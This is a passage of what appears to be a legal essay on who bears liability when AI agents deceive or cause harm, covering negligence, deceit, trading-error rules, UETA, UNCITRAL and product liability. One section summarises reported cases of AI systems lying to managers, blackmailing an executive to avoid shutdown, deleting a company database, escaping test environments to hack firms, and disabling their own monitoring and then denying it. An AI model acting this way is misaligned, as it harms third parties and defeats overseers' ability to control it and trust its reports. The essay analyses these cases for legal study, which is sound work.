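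The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Hoyle, 2024). Moffatt won about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation, or causing loss through a careless false statement to someone the speaker owes a duty of care. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), the airline had failed to take "reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate".

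The claim against Air Canada did not depend on what anyone at the airline knew. The tribunal did not examine how the chatbot worked or how the airline had tested it, and in effect inferred carelessness from the wrong answer. According to Slaughter and May, the UK taskforce thinks a court should focus on careless human decisions about design, testing and deployment, not on the false output itself. Under that approach, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have defeated Moffatt's claim.

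English customers can also claim damages under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 if they made a contract with the business that misled them. The business must pay unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it. The heat pump installer cannot easily prove this, since nobody there had thought about whether the pump suited this customer's radiators. The lack of a human belief, which makes deceit harder for the customer to prove, therefore weakens the business's defence under the Act. The section applies only to the other party to the contract, so it gives the customer no claim against the developer.

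A disclaimer might partly protect the installer. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* advises businesses to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI and may be wrong. But the installer wants customers to trust the agent enough to spend £9,000, and small print does little to change that. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* argues that a general disclaimer should not eliminate the duty when the service gives detailed professional advice for a fee. It also warns against the opposite extreme of letting users sue over medical advice they manipulated a chatbot into giving.

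In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. The agency treats conduct as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decision, so it does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. Sayyed (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, noted in comments to the agency that AI products are not exempt. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves.

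At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" when discussing AI agents, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). He said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. Brinsa stresses that no rule or court decision yet supports Ferguson's position. Ferguson has been more lenient towards companies that only supply a tool. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing software could produce fake reviews, because he thought a supplier should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025.

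Ferguson did support a case against DoNotPay, brought on the same day as Rytr's, which had deceived consumers about what its own AI could do. The installer would answer directly for misleading its customers, and the developer mainly for what it had told people about its model. The agency's proposed policy statement of July 2026 covers a different problem, AI companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. The FTC (2026) thinks such distortion could deceive consumers who expect objectivity.

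A Munich court went further than the FTC in June 2026, in a case about the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). Google had more control over the summaries than an ordinary search engine has over the pages it lists, because its system composed the sentences. Google will appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*). If the ruling survives, a developer that publishes its software's output itself will count as the speaker. English judges have not yet faced the question of who makes a statement that software wrote.

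Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The installer therefore cannot use as a defence the claim that the agent lied of its own accord. But if the customer sues for fraud, she must still prove that a person had the necessary knowledge or intent. The installer can still argue that nobody did, because that denies part of her claim and is not the defence the statute bars.

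### What AI agents have done in tests and outside them

Whether a company should have foreseen an AI agent's lie depends partly on how often such agents lie. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) is an early study from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 trade shares for an invented firm. The model's manager wrote that the firm was doing badly, and then a colleague passed on a secret tip about a merger. Although the model knew that management disapproved of insider trading, it traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs, and then almost always gave the manager a false reason. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually kept up the lie.

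In 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran larger experiments, reported in *Agentic Misalignment*. They gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. Each model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Instructions not to do such things reduced the rate of blackmail but did not eliminate it.

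Apollo Research and OpenAI then tried to train models not to deceive. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models secretly withheld or distorted information in more than 180 test environments. Teaching OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception cut the rate of this behaviour from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested, which the researchers found made it behave better.

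A 2026 experiment came closer to the heat pump example. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs described a simulated vending-machine business in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to make as much money as possible. The model told a customer that her refund was coming and then decided not to pay it. Like the other experiments, this one was artificial, with strong pressure to make a profit and no real victim. The percentages show what the models could do in those situations, but they are a poor guide to how often a shop's chatbot will lie on a normal day.

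By the summer of 2026, AI agents had harmed real companies. In April, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa reports that the deletion took about nine seconds, and that the company had given the agent written safety rules but also the access it needed to delete the database. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes this as "a scenario the developers had not anticipated". Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also breached other organisations during testing.

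An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October, OpenAI described two other cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

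In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their behaviour outside a test may not have improved as much. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*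 (October 2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Applying the law to the institute's test

In the July test, the institute was the deployer and Anthropic was the developer. Suppose that nobody at either organisation wanted the model to deceive an outsider, but that the maintainer had believed the fake accounts and accepted the code, and a company using the project had then lost its customer records.

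A claim in deceit against the institute would probably fail because the fake accounts' statements would be hard to attribute to it. The taskforce's best argument for attributing a chatbot's statements to a business is that the business presents the chatbot as speaking for it. The fake accounts pretended to be independent people, so the maintainer did not know the institute was involved. An AI agent that hides whom it works for is more dishonest than Air Canada's chatbot, yet its deployer has a stronger argument that the agent did not speak for the deployer. If an employee had created the accounts in the course of his job, the institute might have been vicariously liable, but that doctrine does not extend to software.

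American hacking law has a similar weakness. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that such laws are badly suited to AI agents (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). A prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the agent to break in, and there may be no such person if the agent did so after escaping from a test.

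Negligence is more promising for the company that lost its records. The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Enyo Law say this depends on what the system can and cannot do, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have. An attack on an outsider is the kind of act that somebody testing a model's hacking skills on the open internet should guard against, even if they could not predict which project it would target.

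But foreseeability alone is not enough. Freshfields place the taskforce's remark in its discussion of causation, and the claimant must separately show that the institute owed it a duty of care. English judges are reluctant to find such a duty towards strangers who have suffered only financial loss. The company would have a better chance if it persuaded a court to treat the destroyed records as damaged property.

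The institute could not rely much on having told the model to behave. In its own replay, a warning about a real victim made no difference, and PocketOS's written rules did not stop the deletion of its database. A reasonable deployer would therefore restrict what an agent can reach and treat instructions as a second line of defence. The institute might fairly argue that realistic testing requires some internet access, but that access is also a reason to have somebody watching who can stop the test.

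Anthropic's position is different because it did not run this test. A&O Shearman report that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. But Anthropic would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a government testing body checking its model for hacking. A court would more likely ask what Anthropic knew about the model's behaviour without safeguards and whether it told the institute. If Anthropic had given a clear warning, the institute would be the more obvious defendant. If it had seen similar attacks in its own tests and said nothing, the claimant would have a strong argument that both Anthropic and the institute were careless.

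OpenAI was both developer and deployer when its models broke into Hugging Face, so it could not blame a customer for failing to supervise them or claim that it had no access to the developer's test results. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents. An American court may therefore have to decide some of these questions.

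### When continued use becomes reckless

Agent behaviour that was surprising in July may no longer be so by December. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's count. Developers also publish system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in testing. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that the model had attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one test scenario. After publications like these, a developer cannot credibly say that it never imagined an AI agent deceiving or attacking somebody.

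Deployers also have less excuse than before, though this depends on what they have read and which claim they face. Negligence covers what they should have known, but recklessness in deceit depends on what they actually thought, so a manager who has never wondered whether her agent lies is careless at most. In the installer's case, the evidence might build up as follows.

| What the installer's managers know | What reasonable care requires | Are they reckless if they carry on unchanged? |
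|---|---|---|
| Some AI agents have lied in published tests | Testing the agent before customers use it | No |
| The system card for this model reports false promises to customers | Looking for false promises in the agent's conversations | Perhaps, if they decide that they don't care |
| Three customers have complained of false answers about radiators | Stopping the agent from answering such questions until somebody has fixed it | Probably |

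The third row is different because the managers now know the subject of the false statement, the sort of customer who hears it, and that it helps to sell pumps. A manager who reads the complaints and leaves the agent alone because sales are good does not care whether its answers are true. She should have a few days to investigate, since customers are sometimes mistaken, but not six months while the agent goes on selling.

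The second row is harder. Suppose the system card reports one false promise in every thousand sales conversations, and the installer's agent has 20,000 conversations a month. The managers can expect about 20 false promises a month, without knowing which conversations will contain them. That doesn't necessarily make them reckless, because an employer with hundreds of salespeople can also be almost certain that one of them will lie this month. If the managers use a second program to check the agent's claims against the product sheet, and it catches most of the false ones, they plainly care about the truth. If they skip the checks because refunding the few customers who complain will cost less, they have accepted the lies, and a court could reasonably call that fraud.

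An employer is liable for a salesperson's fraud even if no manager suspected anything, but a deployer is not vicariously liable for its AI agent's. A company could therefore reduce its exposure to fraud claims by replacing its sales staff with software that makes false statements just as often. Negligence and the 1967 Act would still protect most customers who bought from the company. They would give less protection to someone whom the agent deceived but who made no contract with the company, such as an investor who bought shares from a third party.

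A developer's greatest risk of liability for deceit comes from its own statements. If its sales team tells the installer that the model never makes false promises, knowing that tests found one in a thousand, that is an ordinary lie by people, and the installer can sue over it. Accurate system cards protect the developer from such a claim. They also give the installer the information it needs to take care.

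### The objection that this punishes testing and disclosure

A company might conclude from this that it should test less and publish nothing. The institute learned how Claude Mythos 5 behaved by running a dangerous test, and its detailed report could help a future claimant. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) says the FTC confirmed its investigation into AI agents after companies had disclosed such incidents. The investigation also covers METR, which evaluates models for safety, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). An investigation is not an accusation, and the agency may want METR's evidence about the developers. But a small evaluator that has to hire lawyers may become more cautious about what it looks for.

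The taskforce has raised a similar worry about repairs. It suggested that an application developer may be more likely to take on a duty of care if it has already issued updates to deal with risks, which could discourage developers from issuing them. A&O Shearman acknowledge this incentive but think the risks of leaving a known fault unrepaired outweigh it, because doing so makes an accident more likely and will make the developer look careless if a court finds that it owed a duty anyway.

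The same reasoning answers much of the objection about testing. Ignorance is a good defence to deceit, as it was to a claim of mistake under the programmer test, but a bad one to negligence. An installer that never tested its agent would have to explain why, and under the 1967 Act it would have no reasonable grounds for believing what the agent told customers. Failing to disclose problems is also becoming riskier. Ferguson has suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, and the three-month delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach worsened OpenAI's position.

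Courts can reduce the remaining disincentive to test by being careful about what a test report proves. A report shows that the company knew of a risk from that date, but whether the company was reckless depends on what its managers did next. American federal courts already exclude evidence of later repairs when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. That rule does not generally cover the report that led to the repair. Extending it to every test report would go too far, because the customer in the third row of the table could then never prove that the managers had read the complaints. It would be more sensible to protect only evaluators who test in good faith, contain their tests properly and promptly tell anyone affected.

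None of this helps a victim when everybody was careful. Even if a developer tests thoroughly and discloses what it finds, and a deployer restricts the agent's access and monitors its work, the agent might still deceive somebody in a way that neither had reason to expect. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. The taskforce notes that, under the ordinary English rule, a loss that is nobody's fault stays with whoever suffers it, which in that case is the person deceived.

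## Rules that allocate loss without finding a state of mind

When nobody knew of a problem and everybody took reasonable care, claims based on knowledge, intent or negligence all fail. Some rules avoid this by making the result depend on something easier to prove, such as a price, a missing control or an injury. The EU's rule on misleading orders works partly this way. Stock market rules go further and let officials cancel a trade if its price differs from a reference price by more than a set percentage.

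### Cancelling trades by price

American market officials can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous". FINRA, the private body that supervises American brokers, defines this in *Regulatory Notice 10-04* as an "obvious error in any term", such as the price or the number of shares. When the price is in dispute, FINRA's officers measure how far it was from a reference price, normally the last sale price before the trade. They do not investigate whether anybody made a mistake.

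The current thresholds are in FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, which covers brokers' off-exchange trades in exchange-listed shares. FINRA (2022) expected other market bodies to file substantively identical proposals.

| Reference price or event | Normal hours, if review is available | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
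| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Since October 2022, officers have rarely been able to cancel trades made in normal hours. For most shares, exchanges now block trades outside price bands that move with the market. An officer can still cancel a trade if, for example, the bands were unavailable or a broker's technical fault let the trade through.

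Suppose a share last sold for $40, which is the reference price. At seven in the evening, a bug causes a firm's program to offer 1,000 shares at $35.50, and another program buys them. The price is 11.25% below the reference price, which exceeds the 10% threshold, so an officer can declare the trade void. If the trade is voided, the seller gets its shares back and the buyer loses a bargain worth $4,500. If the offer had been at $36.50, only 8.75% below the reference price, the trade would have stood and the bug would have cost the seller $3,500.

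Neither side has to prove what the other knew, but the same calculation can undo a trade that nobody made by mistake. The seller might have needed cash that night and chosen $35.50 on purpose. In the evening, an officer may also consider factors such as news, volatility and system faults, but the listed factors do not include what either party wanted. Under a rule like this, the dealer in the earlier example, who knowingly paid ten bitcoin per ether to meet a midnight deadline, could lose a purchase that it would keep under both *Quoine* tests.

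Cancellation can also hurt an innocent buyer. If she has already resold the 1,000 shares at the normal price, she must buy replacements at the current price to deliver to her own buyer. FINRA reduces this risk by requiring its officers to act quickly, generally within 30 minutes of learning of the trade and never later than the start of trading the next day.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

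On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. According to the regulators' joint report that September, a mutual fund company had used an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of futures without regard to price or time. As other traders withdrew, some orders to sell at the best available price were filled at "stub quotes", which market makers post far from the market price to meet a duty to keep quoting. Accenture's shares, worth about $40, briefly sold for one cent. The stub quotes had much the same effect as Boonen's price of ten bitcoin, because they were the only offers left.

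Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports that the exchanges voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, but only those at prices at least 60% away from the reference price. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 therefore got it back, while someone who sold the same share for $17 lost $23. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the event, so neither seller could have known it when trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a pilot with clearer thresholds that September and banned stub quotes in November.

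An error at Knight Capital, a large American broker and market maker, tested the new thresholds on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had updated its order-routing software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which the update accidentally reactivated. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of unwanted ones. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million.

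The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. Because more than 20 stocks were involved, the threshold for cancelling trades was a 30% price move, which most of the stocks did not reach. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so a lower threshold could have saved Knight much more. FINRA's reason for the high threshold is that when an event affects very many trades, market participants may need to know immediately that the trades are final. Under this rule, a firm whose software fails across the whole market gets less protection than one whose software misprices a single share.

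Knight needed an emergency investment of $400 million to survive, and another trading firm acquired it the next year. This was harsh, but Knight was also the firm that could most easily have prevented the error. Traders on the other side could resell what they had bought without worrying that a court would later decide they should have recognised a fault. Some of them probably guessed that a program was malfunctioning, and they kept their profits too.

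### Contracts that no person reviewed

The main American statute on electronic contracting is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in the wording of Ohio's version, as reproduced by the legal database Trellis. An "electronic agent" is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can probably make binding purchases under the statute.

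Section 14 therefore leaves a bad bargain with the party whose program made it, unless another rule provides a way out, and Section 10 provides two. First, if the parties agreed on a security procedure that would have caught an error, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of the error. Second, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can cancel if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, provided that she reports it promptly, takes reasonable steps to return what she received and hasn't benefited from it.

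Suppose a woman mistakenly orders 100 mugs instead of one from a website that takes payment without showing her the total. She can send them back, and the shop bears the loss even if its staff thought she wanted 100. If the site had shown her the total and asked her to confirm, she would not have this right. The shop cannot use its terms to remove the right, so it has a good reason to add a confirmation page.

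Stern and Greenwood suggest in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the same provision could help a customer whose AI shopping agent buys 100 mugs when she wanted one. The provision fits that case poorly because it covers errors made by an individual, and here the software made the error. The customer would have a better argument if she had mistyped the number while instructing another company's agent. A company cannot use the provision because it protects only individuals.

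UETA leaves other errors to the ordinary law of mistake, under which knowledge is relevant again. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The agent also leaves the French hotel a note about the conference in Texas, so the customer could argue that the hotel should have noticed the error.

American law may also help a mistaken party when the other side had no reason to notice the mistake. Under section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a court can undo the contract if enforcing it would be unconscionable, as long as the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a material effect and was not a risk the mistaken party bore. Pulsar might have had a good argument under this section, because it had assumed the exchange was working and was buying ether at 250 times the market price. The court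 would not have had to examine Boonen's state of mind. B2C2 could have replied, however, that anyone who lets an exchange automatically close its position accepts the risk of a bad price.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. Under article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines to whom a system's action is attributed. If they have agreed on none, the action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". That person need not have been aware of the action and cannot deny attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

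The drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was deployed, which resembles the *Quoine* majority's approach. They dropped the idea because national laws differ so much, and left the matter to judges.

Article 8, which is optional, deals with unexpected output. Suppose a hotel's pricing system normally charges about £200 a night. A faulty exchange-rate feed makes it quote £2, and a travel company's AI agent books 500 nights. Under article 7, the quote belongs to the hotel. Under article 8, the travel company cannot rely on the quote if both of these conditions hold:

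- The hotel could not reasonably have expected its system to quote £2.
- The travel company knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the hotel did not expect it.

The booking would therefore probably fail, and the travel company would lose its bargain. If the fault had produced a price of £150, the hotel would have to honour it, because a buyer would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

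The first condition concerns what the hotel should have expected, not what it did expect. A hotel that had seen three similar faults that month would struggle to meet it. But a court should not apply the condition as broadly as Blycha and colleagues' argument about AI agents might suggest. If everyone who uses AI ought to expect strange behaviour, article 8 would almost never help them. A more sensible test is whether the hotel should have expected this kind of quote.

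The second condition raises the same problem as *Quoine*. The guide refers to a reasonable person "in the same situation as the party", but nobody at the travel company saw the price before the booking. The hotel loses if the reasonable person knows only what the company's staff knew, but wins if that person sees the quote. Mance would have preferred the second reading, which is the only one that makes article 8 useful when two programs deal with each other.

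The article covers unexpected actions by software, not a person's typing errors, so it would not help the supplier whose clerk left a zero off the price of refrigerators. The parties' own agreement also overrides it, and the guide expressly preserves trading platforms' rules for reversing erroneous trades.

The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, and a country on UNCITRAL's public list of enactments may still have left out article 8. By the time UNCITRAL adopted this text, more than 90 states had enacted its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which had been available for almost three decades. Businesses may not have to wait for enactment, because *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms that companies could put in their own contracts, though the European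 Law Institute has not yet approved them.

### Duties to test, limit and stop trading systems

Another approach is to make the absence of safeguards unlawful in itself. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, partly because of the damage erroneous orders can do. Brokers with direct access to a market must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders with the wrong price or size, and orders that would exceed a set credit or capital limit.

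Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule, and it paid $12 million. The SEC did not have to show that anyone there meant to send the orders. It relied on the lack of adequate limits, poor procedures for installing new code and the absence of a proper plan for responding to a failure. Before the market opened that day, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails referring to the fault. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

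Those emails resemble the unread log in the caterer's case, but under a duty to maintain controls, an ignored warning is evidence against the firm. The duty therefore removes much of the incentive that the programmer test gives firms to stay ignorant. It also applies easily to learned behaviour, because a regulator can check whether a firm limited its system's prices without having to find out why the system chose them.

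The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are more detailed. Firms must test their algorithms before using them and set limits on the price, value and volume of orders. They must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. They must also review their systems every year and have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders.

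Such controls might have stopped the learned system that offered ether at ten bitcoin. A limit of 20% above the price on other exchanges would have blocked the quote, whatever the system had learned. But the limit must allow for real volatility, because one that is too tight could keep a market maker out of the market when buyers most need it.

These duties are better at preventing errors than at deciding who should pay for them. They do little for the counterparty to a bad trade, because a fine goes to the government and the trading loss usually stays with whoever first suffered it.

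### Judging software by what a careful person would do

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin argue for objective standards across many areas of law. They reason that AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, so a law that requires intent may exempt people who use AI to do what they once did themselves. Liability would fall on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the software, not on the software itself. They would have to meet objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability (liability without fault), or the law could presume that they intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

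Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American politician who sues over a false statement must usually prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule protects people who might otherwise be too afraid to discuss public affairs. Because software doesn't feel fear, Ayres and Balkin would treat a chatbot that defames someone more like a defectively designed product. One objection is that fear of liability could still influence developers. A company facing many claims might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all, which would deprive users of true information as well as false.

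In the heat pump case, a court could apply an objective standard in two ways. It might judge the AI agent's answer as if a salesman had given it. No careful salesman would have ignored the product sheet, so the installer would pay. Or it might ask whether the installer took reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising the agent, and a careful installer might then avoid liability. The first approach does more to stop companies from reducing their liability by replacing staff with software. The second is closer to the UK taskforce's view of negligence, but it leaves some victims without compensation.

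Presuming that people intend foreseeable consequences is riskier. The presumption may be acceptable when the only issue is who should pay for new radiators. In a spoofing prosecution, it could lead a court to find that a manager intended to deceive the market when the manager had only failed to foresee what a profit-seeking system would learn.

### Liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that businesses put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer that took all reasonable care is still liable if a defect in its product causes certain kinds of harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and judges can take into account its ability to keep learning after sale.

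The parents of the infant injured by a household robot could use this directive without explaining what the makers did wrong. If they presented a plausible claim, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if it refused. That eases the catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe. Knowledge still matters to one defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so the manufacturer gains nothing by knowing less than other experts.

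The directive does much less for victims of bad trades and contracts. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use for professional purposes. A purely financial loss does not qualify, so the heat pump customer could not use the directive to recover the £4,000 she spent on radiators. A company could not use it either if an AI agent deleted its business database. The directive also does not clearly cover a model that escapes during its developer's own tests, because the developer may not yet have put it on the market.

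The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents involving AI agents, some during testing.

The broadest current US proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline in November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is not law, only one Republican has backed it, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,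 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers, and does not mention liability to third parties.

The liability provision would go much further than California's AB 316, which only removes one defence. The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example of what the provision could cover. OpenAI's lack of intent would bring that case within the provision and would not be an excuse.

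It is less obvious that the developer should always pay. If a stranger had suffered a loss in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, making Anthropic pay would have been simple for the victim. But the institute ran the test and was best placed to prevent the harm. It might have had little reason to be careful if Anthropic bore the whole cost. A good statute would let the victim recover from the developer and let the developer claim a share from a careless deployer.

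Other proposals concentrate on developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them. A model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable and prevent them from using contracts to pass the cost to their customers. The institute argues that this would encourage developers to make models safe before release. The incentive is real, but it depends on the developer having enough money or insurance to pay for a disaster.

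### What would have changed the result in Quoine

| Rule | Trigger | Who bears the loss | Effect on the *Quoine* trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous-trade rule | Price far from a reference price | The side that gained from the price | Quoine could have cancelled them |
| UETA section 14 | Two programs reach an agreement | The side with the bad bargain | They stand |
| UETA section 10, individual error | A person's error with no chance to correct it | The business using the program | None |
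| Model Law article 8 | Unexpected output that the other side should have recognised | The side relying on the output | Uncertain |
| Trading-control duties | Missing or inadequate controls | The firm pays a penalty, but trading losses stay put | They stand |
| Product Liability Directive | A defect that causes injury or damages private property or data | The manufacturer | None |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A model's unintended action against a third party | The developer | Almost certainly none |

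An erroneous-trade rule would have changed the result most reliably. A price 250 times the market rate exceeds any plausible threshold, so Quoine could have cancelled the trades without proving anything about Boonen's state of mind. Quoine would have needed to write the rule into its terms as an exception to the clause that made filled orders "irreversible".

The wording would have mattered, especially the reference price. Just before Pulsar's order reached B2C2's offers, it had taken others at prices up to one bitcoin. If Quoine had used its own last sale as the reference, the ten-bitcoin trades would still have been far outside the limit, but a slower climb, with each trade priced only slightly above the one before, might have stayed within it. Using a price from other exchanges would have avoided this problem. FINRA can choose a different reference price when a market has prolonged liquidity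 problems or widespread system faults.

Quoine had lent to the customers and stood to lose if they could not pay, so it was not a neutral judge of which trades were errors. A percentage threshold fixed in advance would also have addressed this concern, because B2C2 could have checked the calculation itself.

Under article 8 of the Model Law, the customers could argue that they had not reasonably expected to pay ten bitcoin. They would win if the court asked what a reasonable trader looking at the trades would have known, and probably lose if it considered only what B2C2's founders could have known while asleep. B2C2 would also argue that the "irreversible" clause was an agreement to exclude article 8.

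Ayres and Balkin's approach could have led to much the same result as Mance's, although they write mainly about wrongs and not about undoing contracts. It would judge the sale as though a human trader had made it with the information available to B2C2, and that trader would have recognised the error. A duty to maintain controls would have shifted attention to Quoine, which had left an alarm off and never checked whether customers could afford a forced purchase. That seems a fair account of who was careless, but B2C2 would have kept its windfall.

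### Where the law still needs blame

Rules like these are cheaper to apply than rules about knowledge, and people can predict the result before they trade. The result is also the same whether a person wrote the behaviour or a system learned it. But these rules treat an unlucky firm the same as a dishonest one, and some legal consequences depend on that difference.

Suppose a firm instructs its AI agent to find and exploit suppliers' pricing errors. It gains £1,000 from each of 100 suppliers, and 40 of them notice. If the only remedy is to undo the sale, the firm returns £40,000 and keeps £60,000, so it has an incentive to repeat the scheme. Punitive damages, which American courts can add to punish especially bad conduct, could make the scheme unprofitable, but they generally require malice or something close to it. Imposing them on a firm whose agent exploited a single error because of a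 bug would be unfair, and would have no deterrent effect because nobody had planned to exploit the error.

The same is true of fraud and serious crime. A price threshold or a defective product cannot justify a finding of fraud, which can ruin a company's reputation, or a criminal conviction, which can send a manager to prison. Legislatures create some offences without a mental element, usually for breaches of safety or licensing rules, but the spoofing law covers Coscia's conduct because of what he was trying to do.

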